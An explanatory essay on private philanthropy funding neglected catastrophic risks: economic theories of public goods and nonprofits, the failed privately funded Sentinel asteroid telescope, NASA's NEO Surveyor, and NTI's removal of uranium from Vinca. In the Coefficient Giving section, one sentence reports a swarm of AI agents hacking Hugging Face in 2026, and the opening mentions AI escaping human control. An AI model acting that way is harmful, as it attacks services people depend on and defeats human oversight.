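# Private philanthropy as funder of last resort for neglected catastrophic risks

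## What does it mean for donors to be the funder of last resort?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that could kill or harm people on a global or near-global scale. The usual examples are large asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Although protecting people from these events seems like a job for governments, private donors have paid for some of the work because no government would, or none could in time. A funder of last resort is a donor who pays for needed work that no government, company or other donor would have paid for in time.

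Three organisations have tried to act as funders of last resort in very different ways. The B612 Foundation, an American non-profit, sought donations for Sentinel, a space telescope meant to search for dangerous asteroids, but never raised enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, based in Washington, has paid for nuclear-security and biosecurity work that no government programme covered. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the dominant donor in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from doing catastrophic harm.

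### Why governments pay too little

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so each potential payer is tempted to free-ride by leaving the cost to others. A lighthouse is the textbook example, but asteroid defence is a purer one, because a country that deflected an asteroid could hardly keep the rest of the planet from benefiting.

Governments usually fund public goods through taxes, but they cannot tax the other countries that benefit. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would spare the world $100 million in expected losses. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $5 million, so a government that counts only its own citizens rejects the project, as does every other government in the same position. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that human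 survival is a global public good, and that each government has reason to hope another will pay for safer laboratories or stronger safeguards on AI. He added that the people with most at stake in avoiding extinction are mostly not yet born, so they cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance.

Free-riding can't fully explain why governments spend so little, though. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The baseline version justifies more than 8% of GDP a year, even though it gives no weight to future generations; some other versions justify 1%. If even the lower figure is roughly right, a large rich country has selfish reasons to fund much of this work itself. Something in domestic politics must also be keeping spending low.

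Politicians have little incentive to pay for protection against rare disasters, partly because these disasters are unlikely to happen while they are in office. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year has nearly a 10% chance of happening within a century, but only a 0.4% chance of happening within a four-year term. A politician who pays for protection will almost certainly leave office before anyone can tell what it achieved, and if it works, voters won't see the harm it prevented. No organised group presses for the spending either, because the future victims of a pandemic that may never come don't know who they are, so they can't lobby officials as residents of a flooded town can.

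How much voters are to blame is in dispute. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, whereas preparedness is mostly a public good whose benefits may arrive years after the incumbent has left office.

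In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think this reading is unfair to voters. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that officials underestimate this support and so don't publicise their prevention work, which leaves voters unable to reward spending they never heard about.

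The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes while Gilens and colleagues mostly measured opinions. But both concern floods, storms and epidemics, which recur often enough for people to learn from them. In a public lecture, the policy scholar Jonathan Wiener called the rarer kind of problem the "tragedy of the uncommons" (Wiener, in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*). He argues that societies can learn from experience to manage an overused fishery or pasture, but that they misperceive and mismanage rare global catastrophes. A survey majority for flood defences is therefore weak evidence that a majority would also pay for an asteroid telescope.

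### The central bank comparison

The phrase "funder of last resort" is borrowed from finance. In a banking panic, many depositors withdraw at once, and even a sound bank can fail because it cannot turn its loans into cash quickly enough. A central bank can stop the run by lending when nobody else will. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic advice to lend freely, at a high rate of interest, against good security.

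A donor resembles a central bank in stepping in where others hold back, usually under time pressure, but the two are otherwise not much alike. A central bank has a public mandate and expects to get its money back. It can create money in its own currency, so nobody doubts that it can pay. Much of its power comes from the promise to lend, because depositors who trust that promise have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. A donor has limited money, has no duty to act and can leave at any time, so no one can plan around its help as banks plan around a central bank's. No legislature appoints a donor or sets its remit.

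"Funder of last resort" therefore describes what a donor did on a particular occasion, not a standing role. One hazard does carry over from banking. Banks that expect a rescue take bigger risks, and governments that expect a donor to pay may withhold their own money, which economists call crowding out.

### Three tests

To call a donor the funder of last resort is to claim something about what would have happened without the gift. This claim has three parts, and a gift can satisfy one but not another.

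1. No state would have paid in time.
2. No other donor would have paid.
3. The gift was necessary to the result.

The words "in time" matter because a government that would pay for a vaccine stockpile in five years is no help if the outbreak comes next year. A refused budget request or a law that forbids the spending is decent evidence that no state would have paid. Evidence about other donors is weaker because a foundation rarely explains why it didn't fund a project, and it may have held back because a larger donor was already paying. Whether the donor's money was necessary is a separate question, since a donor may be the only funder of a project that contributed little, or may pay for the last tenth of a project that would have gone ahead anyway on a smaller scale.

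Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that an AI safety organisation like Redwood Research "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient helped to start Redwood and granted it $36 million in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

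Even if he is right, his answer covers only states and companies. It leaves open whether another donor would have stepped in, and whether OpenAI could have found an equally good analyst elsewhere. He also heads the organisation that paid, so his answer is an insider's report. That is stronger evidence than an outsider's inference from dates and grant sizes, but weaker than a measurement. Measurements are scarce here because nobody can rerun the same years without the gift.

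### Four kinds of gap

Governments leave work unfunded for different reasons, and the reason affects how much a donor can do about it.

Sometimes officials want to act and have the money, but lack the **legal authority** to spend it on what is needed. This was the case in 2002, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped pay to remove weapons-grade uranium from the Vinca institute near Belgrade. Filling such a gap can take little money, and a legislature can close it permanently by changing the law.

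Governments can also be slow to respond to new problems. Salamon and Toepler (2015) write in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation* that before a government responds, someone must gather information, rouse a substantial part of the public, persuade officials, draft and pass laws, and set up a programme. A few determined people with money can skip nearly all of these steps. The government may well act later, in which case the donors have let the work start sooner.

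Where **political will** is missing, the state has the power and the means to pay but sees no reason to. Waiting does not help, so the donor may have to pay until the politics change.

**Sheer cost** can also deter governments. Sentinel would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a large sum for a space agency with other plans and a much harder one for a charity to raise. Donors are least able to help in such cases, because they face the same obstacle with a fraction of the state's money.

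Projects often fall into more than one gap, and people disagree about which ones. For example, an agency may say it lacks the authority to fund a project when it is simply unenthusiastic about it.

### Three theories of what donors are for

The economist Burton Weisbrod gave an early formal account of why donors supply public goods in *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, a conference paper (Weisbrod 1972) published as a book chapter in 1975. He imagined seven voters, ordered from the one who wants the least of a public good to the one who wants the most, who each pay the same tax per unit. Majority rule settles on the amount the fourth voter wants. Voters one to three get more than they would like, while voters five to seven get less and would pay for more.

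Those three can move elsewhere, set up a smaller government of their own, or buy a private substitute, as a shipowner buys radar instead of relying on lighthouses. They can also form a voluntary organisation and pay for more of the public good themselves. Most of these options don't work against global catastrophes, which leaves the voluntary organisation. There is nowhere to move to, and the private substitute for pandemic defence is something like a bunker, which protects only its owner.

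Weisbrod saw that his dissatisfied minority has its own free-rider problem, since each of the three would prefer the other two to pay. He thought social pressure and the satisfaction of giving partly overcome it. Very large fortunes, which his small model does not include, offer another way around the problem. A couple with such a fortune can pay for the result alone if they value it at more than its full cost.

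Weisbrod's model also implies that donors will fund a good before the state does, because the government's share can be zero while only a minority wants it. As what he called limited evidence, Weisbrod pointed to sixteenth-century England, where private philanthropy paid for hospitals, dikes, fire-fighting equipment and harbour cleaning long before anyone thought of these as government business. Salamon and Toepler go further and treat voluntary organisations as the normal first response to a new problem. Donors can be the first to fund something and still be its funder of last resort, because the term refers to whether anyone else would have paid.

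If donors are so quick, why not leave the work to them? Lester Salamon, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, answered in an article of 1987, *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government*, and restated the answer with Toepler in 2015. Voluntary giving fails in four characteristic ways:

- *Insufficiency*: donors cannot raise enough money, or raise it reliably enough, for the size of the problem.
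- *Particularism*: they favour particular groups and places, and leave others with nothing.
- *Paternalism*: whoever receives help receives it as a gift and never as a right.
- *Amateurism*: volunteers and enthusiasts do work that calls for professionals.

Salamon had hospitals and poor relief in mind, so his list of philanthropy's weaknesses needs some adjusting for asteroids or AI. Amateurism is probably the least worrying, since the people who design space telescopes are usually professionals. Insufficiency applies directly. Paternalism now affects researchers, who have no right to next year's grant. Particularism becomes more serious when one donor supplies most of a field's money, because the whole field then inherits that donor's blind spots. Salamon thought government was strong where giving is weak, because it can tax, create entitlements and set standards. He therefore wanted the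 two to work together, and would have seen a donor funding a field alone as a problem to fix.

The Stanford philosopher Rob Reich has a different worry, that foundations are unaccountable. His essay in Boston Review discusses the American judge Richard Posner's description of the perpetual foundation as "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody." Citizens can vote out a politician and customers can abandon a firm, but foundations face neither check. Grantees have little incentive to criticise their funders. Foundations also receive tax relief, so the public partly pays for the founder's preferences.

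Reich nonetheless defends foundations on two grounds. His pluralism argument, which is close to Weisbrod's, is that donors with varied tastes pay for public goods that a majority would never choose. His discovery argument is that foundations can run long and risky experiments in public policy because they don't face quarterly results or elections. Firms or the state can then take over whatever works, as American towns took over the funding of Andrew Carnegie's libraries. Reich thinks discovery is the better defence, because pluralism financed by the rich reflects their tastes. In his later book *Just Giving*, he argues that discovery is the proper aim of foundations and leaves pluralism to the giving of ordinary people.

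Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, objects that he takes too formal a view of accountability. Federal judges don't face elections either, it argues, but informal pressures still constrain them. This is a fair point, but in a field where most of the experts depend on one donor, it's not obvious who would put informal pressure on a foundation.

The discovery argument also fits catastrophic risk less well than it fits libraries. A town can see whether people use its library, but no one can see whether a safeguard against a once-in-a-thousand-years event has worked, so there may never be evidence to persuade the state to take over. Where political will is lacking, the state may not adopt even a successful experiment. The donor then goes on paying for years, and its role has to be defended on grounds of pluralism, the argument that Reich himself trusts less.

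### Berger's version

Berger made both arguments in his interview with Smith. He said the right causes for philanthropy are "non-majoritarian" ones, which have a strong ethical case but no prospect of winning half the vote and no clear market constituency. Supporters of such causes are almost exactly Weisbrod's underserved minority. On AI, he added that philanthropy can move sooner, building up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people it trained. He would not leave the job to the companies, since "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere now have AI safety institutes, but he said the institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

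Berger also applies something like the second test when he chooses causes. When asked why Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy, he said it was partly because the field is less neglected than others.

Berger's two arguments differ on whether a donor can eventually stop paying without ending the work. A donor who is early can expect someone else to take over one day. But if most voters will never choose the cause, the donor has no one to hand over to and must either keep paying or let the work stop. Berger did not say which case AI safety will turn out to be, and he may not know.

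Private donors have little money compared with governments. Coefficient Giving is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, from global health to animal welfare. The Gates Foundation, a much bigger giver, made $3.4 billion in grants in 2011, according to Reich's essay. That year, tax relief for charitable giving alone cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion, nearly sixteen times as much.

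## Why did the attempt to fund the Sentinel asteroid telescope privately fail?

In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a small Californian charity, announced that it would raise about $450 million in donations to build and launch the Sentinel telescope. Its total income from 2012 to 2015 was less than 2% of that sum. By 2017 it had abandoned the project. NASA has since taken on the job and expects to launch its own asteroid-hunting telescope in late 2027 at the earliest.

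### A legal duty without a telescope

The American government had already accepted that the search was its job. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's) at least 140 metres across. An object that size could devastate a region. Scientific reports kept recommending a dedicated space telescope, but NASA still relied mainly on a patchwork of ground-based telescopes. By 2015 it expected to miss the deadline, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, first published in *Nature*, and it did miss it. Astronomers estimate that about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 140 metres, and by May 2026 they had found fewer than half, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

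The B612 Foundation dates from 2002, according to Hubbard's *The Sentinel Mission*, and at first it studied how to deflect an asteroid. Its best-known leaders were two former astronauts, Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu, a co-founder who became chief executive. Because an asteroid must be found before it can be deflected, B612 began working in 2010 on a search telescope with Ball Aerospace, a Colorado spacecraft builder that had been developing the idea since 2007.

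Lu and his colleagues presented Sentinel at the California Academy of Sciences on 28 June 2012 as the first privately funded mission into deep space. That September the foundation named a "Founding Circle" of backers from business and finance, as NASA Watch's *B612* records. The foundation planned to raise the rest of the money the way a university raises money for a building.

### The design, and why the orbit was unusual

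Reitsema (2019), Sentinel's former mission director, described the telescope's design to a committee of the US National Academies in *B612 and Ball NEO Survey Studies*. It had a mirror 50 centimetres across and would have detected infrared light. Many asteroids are as dark as coal and reflect little sunlight, but the Sun warms them, so they glow in the infrared. This glow also gives a better estimate of their size than reflected light does, because a small bright asteroid and a large dark one can look the same to an ordinary telescope. A warm telescope glows in the infrared too, so Sentinel's designers had to keep its optics at about 65 degrees above absolute zero and its detectors colder still.

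Sentinel would have circled the Sun at about two-thirds of Earth's distance, close to the orbit of Venus. A telescope on Earth can't search the daytime sky, so it misses asteroids that lie towards the Sun. Sentinel would have looked outward, with the Sun behind it, at the region around Earth's orbit. It would also have orbited the Sun in a little under seven months, giving it a changing view of asteroids that stay out of sight from Earth for years.

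The orbit would also have reduced overlap with the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which early private gifts had helped fund and which was already going to search from the Earth. Telescopes close to one another mostly find the same asteroids. On Reitsema's figures, Sentinel with the same field of view would have been redundant with Rubin if it had stayed near the Earth. This ruled out the obvious way to save money, putting the same telescope somewhere easier to reach.

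In one of two computer models that B612 commissioned, Sentinel alone would have found 83% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres in six and a half years, compared with 60% for Rubin. It would have needed about ten years to pass 90%. Its lead was larger for asteroids over 40 metres on course to hit the Earth within a century, of which it would have found 62% in six and a half years and Rubin 28%. The second model gave Sentinel similar results. B612 stood to gain from favourable results, and no flight ever tested them, but they do suggest that the telescope donors were asked to fund was worth having.

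### What NASA promised

In the summer of 2012, NASA and B612 signed a ten-year Space Act Agreement, the kind of contract NASA uses to work with outside organisations. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* reports that NASA agreed to give technical advice and let B612 use its network of antennas for tracking and communicating with distant spacecraft. In return, B612 would share its technical progress and send its observations to the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid data.

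NASA promised no cash for Sentinel. Its agreement with B612 was "nonreimbursable", and under NASA's standard clause for such agreements, no money changes hands and each side pays for its own part. *Nature* valued NASA's help at roughly $30 million, provided B612 met its milestones. Physics Today's summary of that report, *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015), wrongly described the help as a deal to provide nearly $30 million towards the satellite's development. Such wording can give the false impression that NASA "pulled the funding". A NASA spokesman probably added to the confusion by saying the agency could no longer afford to "reserve funds" for Sentinel, by which he meant money for NASA's own part of the work. SpaceNews reported that, by NASA's estimate, the agency had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time by then.

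The agreement also had a timetable:

- November 2012: B612's contract with Ball begins
- October 2013: preliminary design review
- October 2014: critical design review, the last check before construction
- December 2016: launch

In July 2014 Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, told an advisory group that B612 had met none of the milestones to date. By 2015 the foundation had pushed the launch back twice, to 2019, according to Motherboard's *NASA Has Cut Off the Group That Wants to Save Us*. After six months of talks, NASA gave formal notice on 13 August 2015 that it was ending the agreement, and the news came out at the end of September.

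B612 reasonably replied that it would carry on and could ask for the tracking network again once it had a spacecraft to track. Losing NASA's help was embarrassing and may have put off donors who had seen the agreement as an endorsement, but it cannot explain why B612 had missed its targets for the previous three years.

### What B612 raised

The foundation would not tell reporters how much it had collected for Sentinel, but its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *B612 Foundation*, show its income from all sources. According to Scientific American, the project needed $30–40 million a year to stay on track. The last column of the table compares the foundation's income with the lower end of that range.

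| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Assets at year end ($m) | Income as share of $30m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 2012 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 2013 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 2014 | 4.20 | 1.37 | 3.17 | 14% |
| 2015 | 0.74 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 2% |
| 2016 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 3.76 | 6% |
| 2017 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 3.76 | 8% |

Published fundraising totals differ because they include different years of filings. Reporters covering the broken agreement in 2015 had filings only through 2013, so their figures for 2012 and 2013 add up to $2.8 million. Adding 2014, the foundation's best year of the campaign, brings the total to $7.0 million, and adding 2015 brings it to $7.8 million. Even $7.8 million would have covered only about three months of work at $30 million a year.

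The table overstates what Sentinel received, because the foundation had other activities and had to pay its staff. It could also understate what donors were willing to give, because American accounting rules usually lead a charity to leave out pledges that depend on a future event, such as $20 million promised once others have given $200 million. But if B612 had large pledges of this kind, it would have had good reason to announce them.

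B612's target of $30–40 million a year was probably too low anyway. Reaching $450 million at that rate takes 11 to 15 years, so the target makes sense only if the $450 million included years of operation after launch. But work on a spacecraft is most expensive in the years before it flies, and a 2019 launch left B612 very little time to raise the money.

### Why the donors did not come

The 2015 press reports quote NASA officials, astronomers and the foundation, but no donor who declined to fund Sentinel. Any account of the donors' reasons is therefore an inference, though some explanations fit the facts better than others.

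The most obvious reason is that Sentinel was all-or-nothing. A half-funded space telescope finds no asteroids, unlike a malaria net campaign, which can still buy half the nets with half the money. Suppose a donor thinks the campaign has a 1-in-20 chance of reaching $450 million and expects the gift to be spent either way. For that donor, the effective price of a working telescope is $450 million divided by 0.05, or $9 billion. The odds are worst for the first donors, and other people have little reason to give until they do.

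Economists have a partial remedy, the assurance contract, under which donors pay only if total pledges reach a target. But B612 needed money long before it could reach its target, to pay for engineering and to persuade people that the telescope would work. It could not have refunded donors money it had already spent on design studies. From 2012 to 2015, it spent $5.2 million of the $7.8 million it received.

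Universities raise money for buildings, even though a partly finished building is also of little use. They usually begin with one or two very large gifts, which convince smaller donors that the building will be completed. They can also borrow, or build something smaller. B612 had no comparable lead gift, and no obvious smaller version of Sentinel would have done the same job. An all-or-nothing cost is a serious obstacle for a campaign that depends on many donors, but much less of one for a single donor who can cover it all.

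B612's small size made this worse. In 2011, the year before the announcement, it took in about $90,000 and ended the year with $25,000 in assets. It then sought roughly 5,000 times that annual income. At the end of 2013, two months after the scheduled date for the preliminary design review, it had less than $200,000 left after debts. B612 was mainly seeking large philanthropic gifts, though Motherboard read the episode as evidence of how hard it is to crowdfund a space mission. It needed donors who could give tens of millions of dollars, and few of them will give that much to an organisation that has never managed a project of that size, even one with distinguished astronauts.

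A second explanation is that donors got little in return. This may have put some of them off, but it was probably not the main cause. Sentinel would have been millions of kilometres away, so donors could not have seen it filled with visitors like a museum wing bearing their name. Its data would have gone to a clearing house that shares them with everyone, which left no obvious product to sell. But a charity can name a telescope after whoever pays for it, and nearly all philanthropy lacks a commercial return.

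Donors may also have thought that asteroids were NASA's job. Richard Binzel, an MIT planetary scientist who said he admired the Sentinel team, told *Nature* that so large a problem would need a dedicated space agency effort. Donors had good reason to agree, and to ask why they should pay, because the 2005 law required NASA to do the work. B612 answered, correctly, that the government wasn't doing it. But a donor who accepted this answer could still have decided that lobbying Congress was a cheaper way to get a telescope than buying one.

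Competition from NASA is the weakest of the four explanations. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed NEOCam (Near-Earth Object Camera), an infrared telescope with much the same purpose as Sentinel. A donor who expected NASA to fund NEOCam would have had little reason to give to Sentinel. But NASA had turned NEOCam down in 2006 and 2010, and did not shortlist it until 30 September 2015, when it became one of five proposals to receive $3 million each for further study. B612's fundraising had fallen far behind well before then. The two projects were also less opposed than this explanation implies, since Ball was the partner on Sentinel and would have been the main contractor on NEOCam.

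The best-supported explanation is that the telescope was useless until donors had paid for nearly all of it, and B612 never found a donor large enough to convince others that this would happen.

### Did Sentinel delay NASA's own telescope?

Mark Sykes of the Planetary Science Institute, a member of the NEOCam team, thought B612's failure was good news. He told *Nature* that "the promise of something for free" had been impeding NASA from making a critical investment. If he was right, Sentinel did harm even though it never launched, because the promise of a privately funded telescope had crowded out public money.

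Sykes had a stake in the matter, and the dates don't fit the strong form of his claim well. NASA rejected NEOCam twice before Sentinel was announced. Giving B612 notice may have helped NEOCam, which NASA shortlisted seven weeks later, but NASA was choosing among 16 proposals and must have weighed many other factors. It then passed NEOCam over in the final round, when it could no longer plausibly cite Sentinel as a reason, and funded only further study.

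A weaker form of the claim could still be true. NASA could have asked Congress to pay for an asteroid telescope directly, as a matter of public protection, instead of waiting for NEOCam to win a scientific competition. Between 2012 and 2015, an official who wanted to avoid that request could have pointed to Sentinel, a free telescope due in a few years. Showing that any official reasoned this way would require internal documents or interviews, and Sykes offered neither.

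Sentinel may also have helped. B612 spent these years drawing attention to asteroids. In April 2014, for example, it held a press conference about atomic-bomb-scale impacts that a nuclear-test monitoring network had detected since 2001. It also said it would back any other organisation that built the telescope first. This may have made it easier to win support for NASA's mission, but B612 was far from the only campaigner. The Planetary Society, a much larger space advocacy group, made the mission a top priority, according to an article on its own site (Dreier, 2022, *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*). The claims that Sentinel did harm and that it helped are both inferences, and the claim of harm comes from one insider with a stake in the matter.

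### How NASA came to pay

After the final round of the competition, NASA looked for a cheaper way to do NEOCam's job. By June 2017, SpaceNews reported, it was considering a version that would find and measure asteroids but leave out some of the other science. The project eventually became NEO Surveyor, which belongs to NASA's planetary defence office. This change probably mattered a good deal, because the project no longer had to be more interesting than a mission to Venus to win a science competition. It only had to be the best way of meeting the duty that Congress imposed in 2005.

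NASA formally committed to NEO Surveyor in December 2022. By then, the price had doubled from a high estimate of $600 million to $1.2 billion, and the launch had slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028, according to Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*. Congress added $50 million that winter, but NASA's head of planetary science said the money was not enough to restore the earlier date, as SpaceNews reported.

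In July 2026 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put the full cost of NEO Surveyor at $1,595 million, including launch and operations, of which about $1,229 million is for development. Neither figure has grown since 2022, and the commitment to launch by June 2028 stands. NASA is aiming for September 2027 at the earliest, according to its *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). But GAO also found that the project had little money in reserve, that faults in the detector system had used up time in the schedule, and that engineers had recently discovered they might need three observations of an asteroid instead of the planned two. The sunshade, however, arrived ahead of schedule in May 2026 at the Colorado company that used to be Ball Aerospace, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026).

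NEO Surveyor's telescope is as wide as Sentinel's and will also work in the infrared. It will stay much closer to Earth, about 1.5 million kilometres away in the direction of the Sun. The aim is to find two-thirds of near-Earth objects over 140 metres in five years and 90% in ten to twelve, according to TGRT Haber's *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar*, a Turkish news report. If it succeeds, the United States will meet its target for 2020 in the late 2030s.

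B612's figure of $450 million looks optimistic next to NASA's bill. The comparison is rough, since the two spacecraft differ, prices have risen since 2012, and NASA's oversight costs money that a private buyer might save. But NASA's estimate for a similar telescope doubled once engineers had worked through it in detail. When that happens to a government project, the agency can delay the launch and ask Congress for more money. If B612 had raised $450 million and then needed $300 million more, it would have had to go back to donors who thought they had finished paying, and the telescope would have been useless until they agreed.

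Whether a state would have paid in time depends on the deadline. The US government did eventually fund a similar telescope, NEO Surveyor, so Sentinel was not a project that only donors would ever fund. But if Sentinel had flown in 2019 and performed as modelled, astronomers would by now know of most of the large asteroids that NEO Surveyor has yet to start looking for. The chance of a serious impact in any given decade is small, so the expected harm from the delay is small too, even though an actual impact could do great damage.

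### B612 without a telescope

By June 2017 B612 had turned to other work. Lu told SpaceNews that Rubin and NEOCam had made him fairly confident that others would find the asteroids over 140 metres. He said the real gap was the far more numerous smaller asteroids that could still destroy things on the ground. He now wanted five to ten small satellites, each with a telescope 15 centimetres across.

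These would rely on synthetic tracking. A small asteroid is visible only when it is close, and then it moves so quickly that a long exposure smears its light into a faint streak. Synthetic tracking replaces the long exposure with many short ones. A computer shifts and adds them for each speed and direction the asteroid might have, and the right combination concentrates its light in one spot. Reitsema reported a test with a borrowed Earth-observing satellite in which the method revealed a known near-Earth asteroid that was invisible in the individual frames.

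The satellite plan avoids Sentinel's worst financial problem, because the first satellite can be useful before anyone has paid for the fifth. Lu did not give this as his reason, and the change should not be read simply as a lesson from failed fundraising. Still, everything B612 has emphasised since can be expanded in small steps. In 2017 it set up the Asteroid Institute, a research programme that first funded two postdoctoral researchers at the University of Washington to prepare for Rubin's data. It also began developing software to calculate asteroid orbits independently of NASA and the European Space Agency.

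The foundation's software work has proved easier to fund. Its income reached $5.6 million in 2024, more than in any year of the Sentinel campaign. That would hardly have paid for two months of work on Sentinel, but it can pay a team of programmers for a year. The foundation's highest-paid employee in 2024 was its head of software engineering.

### Lazuli, a telescope with one donor

In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced a private space telescope that looks far more likely to fly than Sentinel did. The Lazuli Space Observatory will have a mirror about three metres across, wider than the Hubble Space Telescope's, and could launch as soon as 2029, according to Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End*. Schmidt Sciences has not published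 a budget, but Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* quotes its director of astrophysics, Arpita Roy, as putting the cost in the "hundreds of millions" of dollars.

*The Lazuli Space Observatory* (Roy, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the telescope's architecture, and by March a team at the University of Arizona was developing two of its three instruments. Lazuli has not flown, and its costs may rise as NEO Surveyor's did. But the Schmidts have already committed enough money for engineers to start work, and B612 failed because it could not secure that much.

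In University of Arizona's *Former CEO of Google spearheads 4 next-gen telescopes*, Pete Klupar, who works on Lazuli, credits the project's quick decisions to its having "one shareholder". Having one donor also helps with the money, because that donor doesn't have to guess whether others will give. In the earlier example, the donor who saw a 1-in-20 chance of success faced an effective price of $9 billion for a $450 million telescope. A donor who could pay the whole bill would face a price of $450 million, plus any costs the engineers had underestimated.

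Lazuli also weakens two of the other explanations for Sentinel's failure. It will earn no commercial return, because Schmidt Sciences plans to give astronomers worldwide access based on merit. Space telescopes have also always been a government responsibility, but that did not deter the Schmidts. Lazuli does, however, offer its donors a naming reward, as part of what they call the Schmidt Observatory System.

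One case can't show how much each of these factors mattered, especially since the two telescopes have different purposes. Lazuli will study distant planets, exploding stars and dark energy, subjects that attract donors for their own sake. Protection from asteroids may have a narrower appeal, or B612 may not have reached the right person. In 2012 a few hundred people in the world could each have paid for Sentinel outright.

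## What has the Nuclear Threat Initiative paid for that governments did not?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has filled more gaps than B612, largely because it chose cheaper ones. Sam Nunn, a former senator from Georgia, and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, started it in January 2001. Turner pledged $250 million over five years and provided much of the early cash, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported. Nunn contributed his experience of nuclear security. He and a fellow senator, Richard Lugar, had championed the American programmes that secured Soviet weapons and materials after the Cold War.

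NTI agreed to spend $5 million on nuclear waste in Yugoslavia. In explaining the decision, it said that as a general rule it does not take on work that is "inherently the responsibility of government" (NTI, 2002).

### The uranium at Vinca

The Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, on the outskirts of Belgrade, held 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in unused reactor fuel. Such fuel is barely radioactive, so a thief could have handled it safely and smuggled it easily. The US government said there was enough uranium for two and a half bombs. *Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003), the fullest account of the operation, puts it at barely enough for one bomb of the crude type that terrorists would probably attempt.

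Vinca also had about 2.4 tonnes of spent fuel, much of it in a decaying storage pool. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, called the pool "a horror story". The spent fuel was of little use to a bomb-maker but endangered people living nearby. The Americans therefore gave priority to removing the fresh fuel from the country, while the Yugoslavs wanted help with the spent fuel. The Yugoslavs knew that the fresh fuel was their only means of getting that help, and had already told American visitors in 1999 that they would not deal with one without the other.

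Congress had voted billions of dollars to secure nuclear material abroad, but it usually barred officials from spending the money on anything that looked like an environmental project. Laura Holgate, the NTI vice-president who handled the deal, explained the restriction to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2002). Cleaning up Vinca's waste counted as environmental work because most of the waste was hard to turn into a weapon, even though the uranium could not be removed without the cleanup.

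In July 2001, after the fall of Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević, State Department official Debra Cagan found a way around the problem by asking NTI to commit $5 million to the spent fuel. She wanted an answer within a week. According to NTI's staff, Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. Nunn explained, and the board's executive committee agreed to the grant. Holgate said the decision took five days and the grant was NTI's largest up to then.

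The deal nearly failed anyway. In February 2002 American negotiators went to Belgrade with an offer of $700,000 for the uranium and orders not to discuss NTI's money, because parts of the State Department disliked involving a private organisation. They left after two days without an agreement. Days later Holgate flew in and promised NTI's support to the Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet, and the two sides soon agreed in principle. They settled the final terms in July. On 22 August a truck took the uranium to Belgrade airport for a flight to Russia, with 1,200 armed guards along the route and two decoy convoys on other roads.

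### Did the deal need NTI's money?

The events of February 2002 are unusually good evidence that the project depended on NTI's support. Domazet refused a deal when NTI's money was not on offer, but agreed to one in principle within days, after Holgate promised NTI's support. The State Department official who came with her had not led the failed talks, so the change of negotiators may also have helped. Nunn said he believed the project would not have gone ahead without NTI, and the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, told NTI that its efforts had been "critical". Both men had reasons to be generous about NTI's role, but the sequence of the talks supports their accounts.

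The Yugoslavs had known about NTI's money since August 2001, when American diplomats presented it as part of a package. They may have refused $700,000 in February because they were waiting for NTI's $5 million. But their position in 1999, before NTI existed, suggests that they would have held out for help with the spent fuel anyway. Other inducements also mattered at the end. The Americans promised to organise an international donors' conference, and one participant recalled hints that other US aid was at stake.

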